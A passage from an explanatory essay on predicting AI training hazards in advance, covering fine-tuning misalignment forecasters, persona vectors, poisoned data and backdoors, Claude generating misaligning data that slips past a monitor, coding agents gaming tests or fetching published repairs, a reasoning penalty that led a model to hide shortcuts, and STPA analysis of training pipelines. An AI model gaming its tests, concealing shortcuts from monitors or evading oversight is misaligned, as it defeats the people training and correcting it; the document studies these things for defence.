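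Chen and colleagues fitted their forecaster to results from the 12 weaker models. They tested it on the five stronger ones, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, using nine datasets left out of the fitting. A lab is in a similar position when it fine-tunes a stronger model on new data, although all five models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 combinations of model, dataset and failure mode tested, or 22%.

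### The forecaster's four signals

The forecaster uses four numbers, all of which are available before the model is fine-tuned:

- α, how often this failure mode emerged in the earlier fine-tuning runs;
- γ, how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure mode;
- B, the highest value of γ that the dataset gets for any failure mode;
- b, how often the model already chooses the misaligned answer.

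Two language models produce γ. One samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. The other reads the report and some of the examples, then scores the dataset for each failure mode. B measures how broadly the dataset corrupts a model, because a dataset that pushes strongly towards one failure usually causes several.

A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, combines the signals:

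p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

In this formula, each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. B and γ nearly always rise and fall together, since B is the largest of the γ scores. If both are one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 48%, and if both are one below, it falls to 2%. The minus sign in front of γ is a side effect of this overlap and does not mean that pushing a model towards a failure makes the failure less likely. The forecasts were just as accurate without γ.

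### How accurate the forecasts were

Chen and colleagues used three measures of accuracy, including AUROC, which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Their forecaster scored 0.801. When they showed 17 leading language models 100 training examples and asked them to make the forecasts directly, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

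The forecaster scored 69.7% on balanced accuracy, which is the share of yes-or-no forecasts that would be correct if the failure emerged in half the cases. Guessing scores 50%. Suppose the forecaster is right 70% of the time both when a failure will emerge and when it won't. In 100 cases with the benchmark's base rate of 22%, it would flag about 15 of the 22 real problems, along with 23 false alarms. A flag would raise the probability of a problem from 22% to about 40%, and the absence of one would lower it to about 11%. Such forecasts are accurate enough to help a lab decide which data to examine first, but they would be a poor basis for approving a dataset.

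The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Always forecasting the 22% base rate would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17, which is a fairer comparison than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The forecaster scored 0.134, about 23% lower than the base-rate score.

| Forecast based on | Reads the data | AUROC | Brier score |
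|---|---|---|---|
| The overall base rate of 22% | No | 0.5 | 0.173 |
| The failure mode's own base rate (α) | No | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| α and the model's starting rate (b) | No | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| All four signals, combined by the formula | Yes | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| All four signals, combined by GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0.785 | 0.206 |

Much of the forecaster's success came from information about which failures are common. But α and b are the same for every dataset, so they can't help a lab choose between two datasets for the same model. When Chen and colleagues looked at one failure mode at a time, α alone was no better than guessing, while a forecaster that also read the data reached an AUROC of 0.80.

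The last row of the table shows that a forecaster can rank cases well and still give bad probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, but its Brier score was worse than that of someone who always said 22%.

Reading the data did not help the forecaster predict how different models would respond to the same dataset. Differences between failure modes accounted for 8% of the variation in the training results, differences between datasets for 33%, and differences between models for 19%. The remaining 40% came from particular pairings of model and dataset, or from noise. A forecaster that relies mainly on the dataset will fail to predict most of that 40%.

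Results from smaller models also helped, as the evidence on scale would suggest. When three leading language models could also see how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data, their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. They still scored below the forecaster that read the data, which did not need anyone to train a model on that data first.

### Known failures and multiple-choice answers

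These results are good evidence against the practical version of Premise 1, but only for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. All the datasets had about 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or pretraining.

The forecasts also predict answers to multiple-choice questions, which may differ from what a model does in a long conversation. Chen and colleagues came closest to checking this when they used the forecasts to filter training data. They removed 244 of 1,000 real conversations, choosing the ones that seemed most likely to cause problems. Misaligned multiple-choice answers became less common in all four models, but by less than 0.3 percentage points in three of them. For GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random worked better.

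They then had another AI model hold conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1 and score its behaviour from 1 to 10, where higher is more concerning. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on all the data and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered data. The last two scores are too close to tell apart. The original conversations contained little misalignment to remove, so this result is weak evidence against the forecasts. It is still unclear whether the forecasts apply outside multiple-choice tests.

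More basically, someone has to name a failure mode before anyone can forecast it. The forecaster also benefits from hindsight, because few people would have thought to include B before the discovery of emergent misalignment. A lab can therefore use the method to predict new cases of a known problem, but there is much less evidence that it could reveal a new kind. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by hiding some failure modes from the forecaster and checking whether B still gives a warning.

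### Using the starting model to inspect the data

Some datasets look harmless to any reader, like the lists of numbers in the experiments on subliminal learning, but a lab can still examine how its existing model responds to them internally. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In 2025, a different team, whose first author is also named Chen, found that traits such as sycophancy correspond to directions in these activations. The team called these directions persona vectors.

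Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how to find one. The researcher prompts a model to show a trait, prompts it again to show the opposite, and keeps the responses that clearly do so. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of responses:

v = h⁺ − h⁻

To screen a dataset, an analyst runs the model on the training examples and measures how far its activations point along a trait's vector v. If they point strongly in the direction of sycophancy, training on the data will probably make the model more sycophantic. The analyst needs a separate vector for each trait, so this method also depends on knowing which traits to look for.

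Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used activations to forecast behaviour without choosing a direction first. They averaged a model's activations over a dataset, added a multiple of this average to the model's activations as it answered test questions, and treated the answers as a forecast of what fine-tuning on that dataset would do. For Qwen3-14B, this took at most about a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning. The datasets carried hidden preferences that neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could detect.

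| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction of change for three of the four preferences, but it badly underestimated the size of the change for Reagan. It got the direction wrong for New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the New York preference, to 0.8%, so the fall was mostly due to fine-tuning in general rather than to the hidden signal. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. A lab making a real forecast wouldn't know which multiple was best, so it should expect to do worse.

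Similar methods can help with preference training, in which the data are pairs of responses with one marked as better. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, note that the ideal result of training with a reward r, and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y, π*(y) is the trained model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5 and people's choices give flattering answers one extra point of reward. Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer over an otherwise similar plain one by e² ≈ 7.4, whether or not anyone meant to reward flattery.

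Bhalla and colleagues look for such accidents before training. They use a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, then test which concepts are significantly more common in the preferred responses. They applied this method to Dolci, a widely used public dataset, and found that training on its preferences made a model easier to persuade to ignore its safeguards. The data were meant to improve the model, and a reviewer checking them only for harmful content could easily have missed this effect.

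### Data that pass inspection

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Anthropic researchers Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of review can be defeated. They gave Claude the task of producing training examples that would cause misalignment in a small research model but still get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it eventually succeeded.

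The contest was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. Nobody optimizes ordinary training data to fool a particular monitor, so the result is a poor guide to how often harmful data get through by accident. It matters more to a lab that accepts data from outsiders or from AI models it does not fully trust, because a clean screening report is then weak evidence of safety, especially if the supplier could test the data against the same screen.

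The other problem can arise even if the screen judges every example correctly. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned data have little effect on a model trained on them alone, but create a backdoor once the lab adds similar clean data. They suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If two features always appear together in the poisoned data, the model cannot tell which one goes with the bad behaviour, but other examples can make this clear.

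Their experiments used small models and purpose-built data, and did not cover pretraining. But they show that a lab cannot always establish that a batch of data is safe by examining it separately, or even by training a test model on it alone, so the lab needs to review the final mixture. Chen and colleagues' forecaster evaluates whole datasets, including mixtures, by checking a sample of examples for corrupting patterns, and could easily miss an effect that depends on how the examples combine.

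### Fine-tuning an existing model and pretraining a new one

Most of these methods rely on a model that already exists. A lab about to pretrain a new model has only random weights, which contain no persona vectors and produce no learned behaviour to measure. The lab can still read samples of the training text, and it may have results from earlier models trained on similar text. But AlignmentForecastBench has no equivalent for pretraining, and building one would be extremely expensive because each answer would require a full pretraining run.

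The wait for a usable model may be short, however. Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined saved checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, and could extract persona vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early vectors to the finished model's activations still changed its behaviour in the expected way. A lab might therefore pause early in pretraining and use the partly trained model to screen the rest of the text. This is only a possibility, because steering a model with a vector is different from forecasting how training on trillions of words will change it. The early vectors also pointed in rather different directions from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

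It is hard to connect a model's behaviour with its pretraining data even after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for tracing a finished model's outputs back to particular training examples. It reports that approximation errors build up during training, that results vary between runs, and that the largest models strain available memory and computing power. For pretraining from scratch, the practical version of Premise 1 is therefore still plausible for most specific kinds of misbehaviour.

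The coding agent's lab is in a better position because it has a starting model, but most of the attempts its agent will learn from do not exist before the training run. The lab can have the starting model attempt some of the tasks and inspect the results, which should resemble the data from the first steps of training. Later attempts may look quite different as the agent discovers new ways to score. But the lab can already read the tests and the scoring rule, and these will determine which of those attempts training makes more common.

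## Analysing what an objective and its environment reward

The coding agent's lab can read its tests and scoring rule before training, so it doesn't need the agent's final weights to look for and remove unwanted ways of earning a point. An analyst lists the behaviours that would score and checks which of them the environment allows. The environment is everything the agent can see or change while it works, such as files, commands and network connections. The lab then changes the scoring rule or the environment to remove the bad options.

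The problem has been known since at least December 2016, when OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. This is a case of reward hacking. Researchers also use a slightly broader term, specification gaming, for any behaviour that satisfies a stated objective while defeating its purpose.

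### Rewarded behaviour and learned behaviour

An agent will not necessarily learn a behaviour that would score well. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviours the agent tries, so what the agent learns also depends on how the starting model tends to behave.

Suppose the coding agent gets one point for repairing the code and one point for emptying the test files. In an idealized version of training, everything that earns the same reward gets the same boost. Say that each passing attempt becomes 50 times more likely relative to a failing one. The results (with invented starting rates) are very different for easy and hard tasks:

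| What the agent does | Easy task, before | Easy task, after | Hard task, before | Hard task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the code | 20% | 89% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Empties the test files | 1% | 4% | 1% | 32% |
| Fails | 79% | 7% | 98.9% | 64% |

The scoring rule is the same in both cases, but on the hard task cheating becomes by far the most common way to pass. The lab should therefore look most carefully at tasks that its starting model almost never solves honestly. Real training is more complicated, partly because a habit learned on one task can carry over to others.

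*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that in one task, training increased both the amount of real work agents did and how often they benefited from resources they had no permission to use. In another task, where the reward depended on a reported score, that score rose almost to its maximum while the actual repairs got worse.

Some violations appeared on tasks where the starting model had shown none. The starting model may already have committed them occasionally, because a small sample can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 2% of attempts, a sample of 48 attempts has a 38% chance of containing no cheating.

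### When guessing pays

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination persists after fine-tuning largely because the usual tests reward guessing.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so any guess with some chance of success beats admitting ignorance. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. The expected score of a guess becomes

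p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.6, which is worse than not answering. With an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.2.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which scores software repairs by running tests. The coding agent's scoring rule has the same flaw, because the agent earns nothing for honestly reporting that it could not find the bug but might earn a point for a doubtful patch.

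Models do guess even when told not to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

The analysis identifies a pressure towards guessing but does not predict the size of the effect. How often a particular model guesses also depends on how often it is unsure and on what else its developer rewarded. If the analysis is right, a developer who penalized wrong answers should get a model that guesses less.

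For pretraining, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum hallucination rate. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A base model (one that has had only pretraining) should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of those further questions.

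This forecast is an exception to the difficulty of predicting what pretraining will do, because it requires only the text and the objective. It assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. Fine-tuning can make the two diverge, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answered from a list of known answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

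### Failures derived from next-word prediction

McCoy and colleagues applied similar reasoning to pretraining in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). A system trained to predict the next word does well by favouring likely text, so they expected language models to make more mistakes when the correct answer is an unlikely string of words, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter.

One such task is decoding a simple cipher, such as one that replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet. The rule works equally well for any message, but GPT-4 decoded messages correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

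GPT-4 is now an old model, and McCoy and colleagues had some benefit of hindsight because they were explaining a kind of system that already existed. But their argument relies only on the training task, the training text and the architecture, all of which developers know before training. It worked better for predicting weaknesses than strengths. McCoy and colleagues call it remarkable that a system that predicts words can decode such ciphers at all.

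### Drawing the coding agent's incentives

Everitt and colleagues developed a more formal method in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019). A causal influence diagram shows an agent's decision, the things it can affect and the score it receives. An arrow joins two items if the first directly affects the second. A small diagram for the coding agent has five arrows:

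- from the agent's commands to the code;
- from the agent's commands to the test files;
- from the code to the score;
- from the test files to the score;
- from the code to whether the customer's bug is gone.

An agent can have an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to the score. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive. The code and the test files both lie on such a path. No arrow leads from the customer's bug to the score, so the agent gains from fixing the bug only through the tests. If the lab stores the test files where the agent cannot write to them, it removes the arrow from the agent's decision to those files, and the incentive to tamper with them disappears.

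The diagram contains no numbers, which makes it useful before training, when none are available. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that, as a result, the method can't compare the strength of different incentives. For example, the diagram doesn't show whether the agent is more likely to repair the code or to empty the test files.

An analyst must also know which arrows to draw. According to *Agent Incentives*, many of them follow directly from the designers' choices. But if the lab forgets that a copy of the finished repair is in an old folder, the diagram will have no arrow for it, and the analyst will miss the incentive to look there.

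### Ways to pass without fixing the bug

Training environments contain many loopholes like the forgotten folder. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion weights in 147 environments and described in detail how it cheated. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) instead asked existing models to write bad repairs that would pass a task's tests. Together they found most of the tricks that the coding agent's lab would need to consider. The file-name example in this table is Rajan's, and the others come from Zarov and colleagues.

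| Way to pass | Example | Change that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper with the scoring | A test program read its result from a file that the agent could write | Keep tests and scoring outside the agent's machine |
| Read the answer in error messages | Each failed attempt returned the names of the hidden tests | Report only the result and the score |
| Find the repair in the project's history | In 519 of 2,698 tasks, the finished code was still in the project's main branch | Remove everything later than the task |
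| Download the published repair | Agents fetched it from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects | Block the project and all copies of it |
| Recognize the tests | A patch changed security settings only for the file names used in the test | Write new tests for each attempt |
| Always give the same answer | Answering "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score | Make such answers score about zero |

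An engineer could find most of these faults before training by reading the files and trying a few obvious tricks. Tests that are too weak are harder to notice. Rajan studied 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, and compared the results of running each passing patch and the official repair on the same inputs.

Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the official repair in 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8%. Many of these differences might not matter to a user. The shares fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if the patch has to differ on an input that the bug report mentions. But the gap between the two models should concern the lab, because an audit with today's model may miss tricks that the agent finds after weeks of training.

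Rajan also checked 873 successful attempts from the data used to train an open coding agent. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong repairs that the tests had accepted. Other AI reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person labelled the attempts. One of the wrong repairs removed security checks from a login service. A lab that trains an agent on such examples rewards it for creating the kind of hazard that customers would worry about.

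Tests added to block bad patches can also reject correct ones. When Rajan had a language model write such tests, 61.9% of them also rejected the official repair. The lab would have to run each new test on a correct repair before using it.

Some developers have made these audits a routine part of preparation. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a "hack agent" that searches coding environments for leaks. Engineers close the leaks and run the agent again. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reward models, networks that score answers in place of a person. One model searches for answers that earn undeserved scores while another learns to recognize them.

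### What the first audit missed

Zarov and colleagues also audited their environments before training, but they still had to make 305 fixes to the software for 114 environments during the run. These fixes addressed crashes and broken tasks as well as opportunities to cheat. But the researchers found many kinds of cheating only by watching the agents, and concluded that the model in training is "the most thorough auditor".

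This is good evidence for Premise 4, that training and testing reveal hazards in time to act, at least for cheating on isolated machines. It is weaker evidence for Premise 1, because the first audit missed a finished repair in the project's history that it could have found before the run started.

Closing one route often led the agents to another. In one set of tasks, after the engineers removed later versions from the history, the agents fetched the repair or the project from GitHub in 24 of 66 attempts. Those 24 attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

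In another case, the designers predicted the kind of cheating but not the version that would defeat their precaution. They had asked agents to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form that a computer can run. They expected that an agent might instead store the right outputs for the public test programs, so they also scored each compiler on copies of those programs with only the names and spacing changed. One agent built a table that ignored names and spacing, so it worked for all 518 altered programs. That agent scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

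Zarov and colleagues then altered the structure of the programs, and the table failed on 98.6% of them. They recommend enforcing the property that matters instead of blocking one trick at a time. For the compiler, this means generating new test programs for every attempt so that an agent can't store the answers in advance.

Clearer instructions can also help. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five cheated to satisfy the test, in 88% of attempts overall. When the researchers added one sentence specifying which had priority, none of the models cheated in 280 attempts, and they reported the conflict in 279. These models had already been trained, however. If the coding agent's lab added the sentence but continued to reward only passing tests, training would push the agent to ignore the sentence.

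### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. The run was not part of any released model.

The model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% during training, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's finding that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, so the model was not cheating less. It also quotes the result of a similar run without the penalty on reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused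 the change.

A short calculation would have predicted the direction of the change. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, and the model loses c points if its reasoning mentions the shortcut. Mentioning it leaves the model with 1 − c points, so staying silent earns more whenever c is above zero. The calculation doesn't predict the size of the change, and at the end of Google's run the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

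Baum (2026) makes the general point in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favour breaking a safety rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty from an imperfect monitor. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

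The penalty's effect was foreseeable, but not from the intended objective alone, because nobody intended the penalty to apply there. That mistake was a hazard in how people ran the training, and an analyst would have had to check the run's actual setup to find it.

### Models that learn something other than the reward

The main objection to this analysis is that a model need not learn to pursue its reward. Training selects behaviour that scores well on the training tasks, and different aims may produce the same behaviour there. If the model learns the wrong aim, it may pursue it capably in new situations, where the aims lead to different behaviour. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

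Suppose the tests match what the customer wants in every task the coding agent trains on. An agent that tries to satisfy the tests and an agent that tries to satisfy the customer will then earn identical scores. They will behave differently only when a test is wrong. In the similar experiment with contradictory tests, two Claude models followed the specification without being told to, while the other five models followed the test. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that when two policies earn the same reward, which one the agent learns depends on what the architecture, training algorithm and pretraining make easiest to learn.

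Evidence also conflicts on whether reinforcement learning makes models care about the reward itself. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies AI deception, reported a method for detecting models that had learned to please whatever graded them. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained on test scores ends up wanting high scores.

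The reply is that the analysis holds whatever the model wants. If emptying the test files earns a point and the agent sometimes tries it, training will tend to make the agent do it more often, whether it ends up with an aim or just a habit. Either way, the lab has good reason to protect the files.

The objection does show that a list of rewarded behaviours is only a list of candidates. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examined 42 strategies a model might use to change another model's beliefs. Misrepresentation and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with success, and training made several dishonest strategies more common. But some honest strategies also worked, and the paper concludes that training could favour whichever successful strategies were easiest to find.

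Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures during training make a trait more common. Diagrams and simple calculations can't forecast how strongly a reward will affect a new model, but measurements from earlier runs might eventually help labs do so.

Analysing rewards is least useful for behaviour that the reward does not directly affect. Beigi and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on code became more sycophantic, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. *why do models task game* also reports that models that cheat more on agent tasks invent more answers to impossible questions. It treats this as weak evidence of a shared tendency, since both behaviours could instead reflect the developer's priorities.

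Training may also weaken behaviour that it doesn't reward. Throughout training, the agents that Zarov and colleagues studied almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves. But in two of three test scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack, the agents became less likely to report other agents' misconduct to people. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, though their experiments did not isolate the cause. They plan to try rewarding agents for reporting misconduct.

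## Hazard analysis of the whole system with STPA

Some of the coding agent's hazards would be the same whatever it learned, contrary to Premise 2 (that the hazards of a neural network are facts about its behaviour). For example, if a training run restarts by itself after the safety team has stopped it, the lab has lost control of the run even if the agent behaves well.

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards of this sort, and they can begin before the system exists. The method comes from the work of MIT professor Nancy Leveson, who argues that accidents result from inadequate control as well as from parts that fail.

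### Accidents in which nothing broke

Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into components, estimate how likely each one is to fail, and combine the results. In the handbook for STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe accidents that this approach misses. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut off its descent engines as soon as it landed. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software requirements didn't mention these signals, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded, but the software engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor. In response to a false signal, the software shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

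No part of the lander had broken, and the software had met its requirements. The fault lay in how the parts worked together.

Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses commands using a process model, which represents the state of the process. An accident can happen because this model is wrong, because a command comes too late, or because nobody is responsible for giving it.

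Leveson and Thomas warn beginners not to list "brake failure" as a hazard of an aircraft, because it is a possible cause of the hazard, which is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. By the same rule, "the agent is deceptive" is a possible cause of a hazard of the lab's training system, rather than a hazard itself. The hazard could be that customers use an agent that writes dangerous code, and poor tests or a rushed deadline could also contribute to it.

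Under this engineering definition, Premise 2 confuses hazards with one of their causes. A defender could reply that the definition doesn't matter if the lab still has to predict the model's behaviour to prevent the hazards. The way to answer this fair challenge is to carry out an analysis and see whether it requires such predictions.

### The coding agent's training pipeline

STPA has four steps. Analysts decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them, draw a diagram of who controls what, look for commands that could create a hazard, and work out why those commands might occur. Leveson and Thomas consider STPA most efficient when it begins before designers have settled the details. The analysis requires at least one controller, one command and one controlled process.

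Suppose the coding agent's lab wants to prevent three losses: the destruction of customers' data, the theft of the model's weights, and harm to customers from dangerous code. An analyst might list these hazards for the training pipeline:

- The run continues after the people responsible have decided to stop it.
- The agent can reach live systems during training.
- Staff or customers use a checkpoint that nobody has adequately tested.

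The analyst reverses each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the agent must not be able to reach live systems during training". The analyst also plans for what happens if the constraint fails. If the agent reaches a live system, the lab must detect this and cut the connection before the agent does any damage.

The next step is to draw the control structure, in which each controller gives commands to those below it and receives feedback from them.

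| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Approves the run, its deadline and the release | Progress reports and safety reports |
| Safety team | Sets conditions for the run and can order it to stop | Alerts and test results |
| Training engineers | Choose the settings and start the run | Scores and error logs |
| Automated launcher | Starts jobs on the lab's computers and restarts them after crashes | Whether each job is running |
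| Model | Types commands on its training machine | The results of its commands |

The model appears as a controller because it gives commands to a computer. Leveson and Thomas stress that including a command in the diagram does not imply that anyone will obey it. The diagram therefore suits a model whose future aims nobody knows. It also immediately exposes a fault, because it shows that the launcher receives no information about why a job ended and so can't distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop.

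The analyst then examines each command. An unsafe control action is a command that creates a hazard in a particular situation, and there are four ways this can happen. The handbook illustrates them with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

| Problem with the command | Aircraft brakes | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The system does not brake after landing | Engineers do not remove a live password from the run's settings |
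| Giving it is unsafe | The system brakes during a normal take-off | The launcher restarts a run that the safety team has stopped |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The system brakes too late after landing | Leadership approves a release before the tests finish |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The system stops braking too soon | The safety team ends extra monitoring before finding the cause of an alert |

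According to Leveson and Thomas, these four categories are provably complete. An analyst may still miss some situations in which a command would be unsafe.

In the last step, the analyst looks for causes. For the unwanted restart, they might include the following:

- Engineers programmed the launcher to restart every job that ends, because long runs often crash.
- The status message reports that the job has ended, but not that the safety team ended it.
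- The stop order reaches the main launcher but not its backup.
- The job ends, but other programs that it started keep running.

These causes lead to requirements. A stop order must put a hold on the run, every launcher must check for a hold before starting a job, and only the safety team may lift the hold. Before the real run begins, the engineers must rehearse a stop and confirm that nothing keeps running.

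The live password might remain in the settings because an engineer copied them from an older job, or because the engineers' screens show scores but not passwords. The engineers might also delete the password from the settings while a training machine still has a copy. The launcher should therefore reject any job with an unapproved password, and the lab should change an exposed password instead of just deleting it.

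To set these requirements, the analyst has to assume only that an agent with a live password could misuse it, maliciously or by mistake. The analyst doesn't have to predict what the model will learn. A review that found either of these faults the day before training would be useful.

### Outages at Google

The restart is an invented example, but Google had a real outage with similar causes. In an article published by USENIX, Google engineers describe an automated tool that reduces the computing quotas of internal services that don't use their full share. In 2021, the tool received incorrect data about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

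For those weeks, the system was in a hazardous state, but no loss had occurred. The engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the tool calculated quotas but less to the data it received. They report finding the same weakness in many other systems.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites an early trial of the method at Google, on which two engineers worked part-time for five months. According to the trial's report, the same analysis done at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google began training staff in STPA in 2021 with a class of 40. Its engineers were still promoting the method in 2026, when Klein, Barroso and Holtaus (2026) offered, in *STPA for Software Workshop*, to teach other companies' engineers how to find outages "waiting to happen".

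Google's continued use of STPA suggests that its engineers find it worth the effort. The figure of four incidents is weaker evidence, because the cause of an outage is much easier to recognize afterward and because Thomas, who co-wrote the report, also helped write the STPA handbook. The four incidents were also ordinary software outages, not accidents caused by something a neural network had learned.

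### What public documents leave out

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent. They based the company's controls on laws and on real companies' safety frameworks and reports. They studied the model's use inside the company, not its training, but the coding agent's lab would be in the same position if its staff started using the agent before testing was complete.

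Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a related method, checks a written description of how an organization intends to run a system. The analyst looks for commands with no controller, controllers with no feedback, and conflicting responsibilities. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 points where the public documents were incomplete or inconsistent.

The documents described technical controls such as monitoring in some detail, but were less clear about who was in charge. They named nobody responsible for:

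- maintaining the rules on what the agent may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk and producing the quarterly summaries that California law requires;
- pausing or restricting a model already in use;
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

The documents named an executive who could allow staff to use a model temporarily before its full audit, but nobody with the matching power to cut back its use. This gap may be narrower than Carlucci and colleagues suggest. Their own list of controls includes a general power for the executive to restrict deployment when making decisions about scale, so the documents mainly lack a named person who can withdraw a model from use.

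Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned all these jobs privately. Their results cover only what outsiders can verify. The coding agent's lab could check its own list of responsibilities before training and assign someone to any that are unfilled.

### Stop commands that come too late

The STPA part of the study identified eight hazards. In one of its unsafe control actions, the safety staff shut down an agent only after it has done harm, perhaps because they needed approval or because the warning was waiting in a queue.

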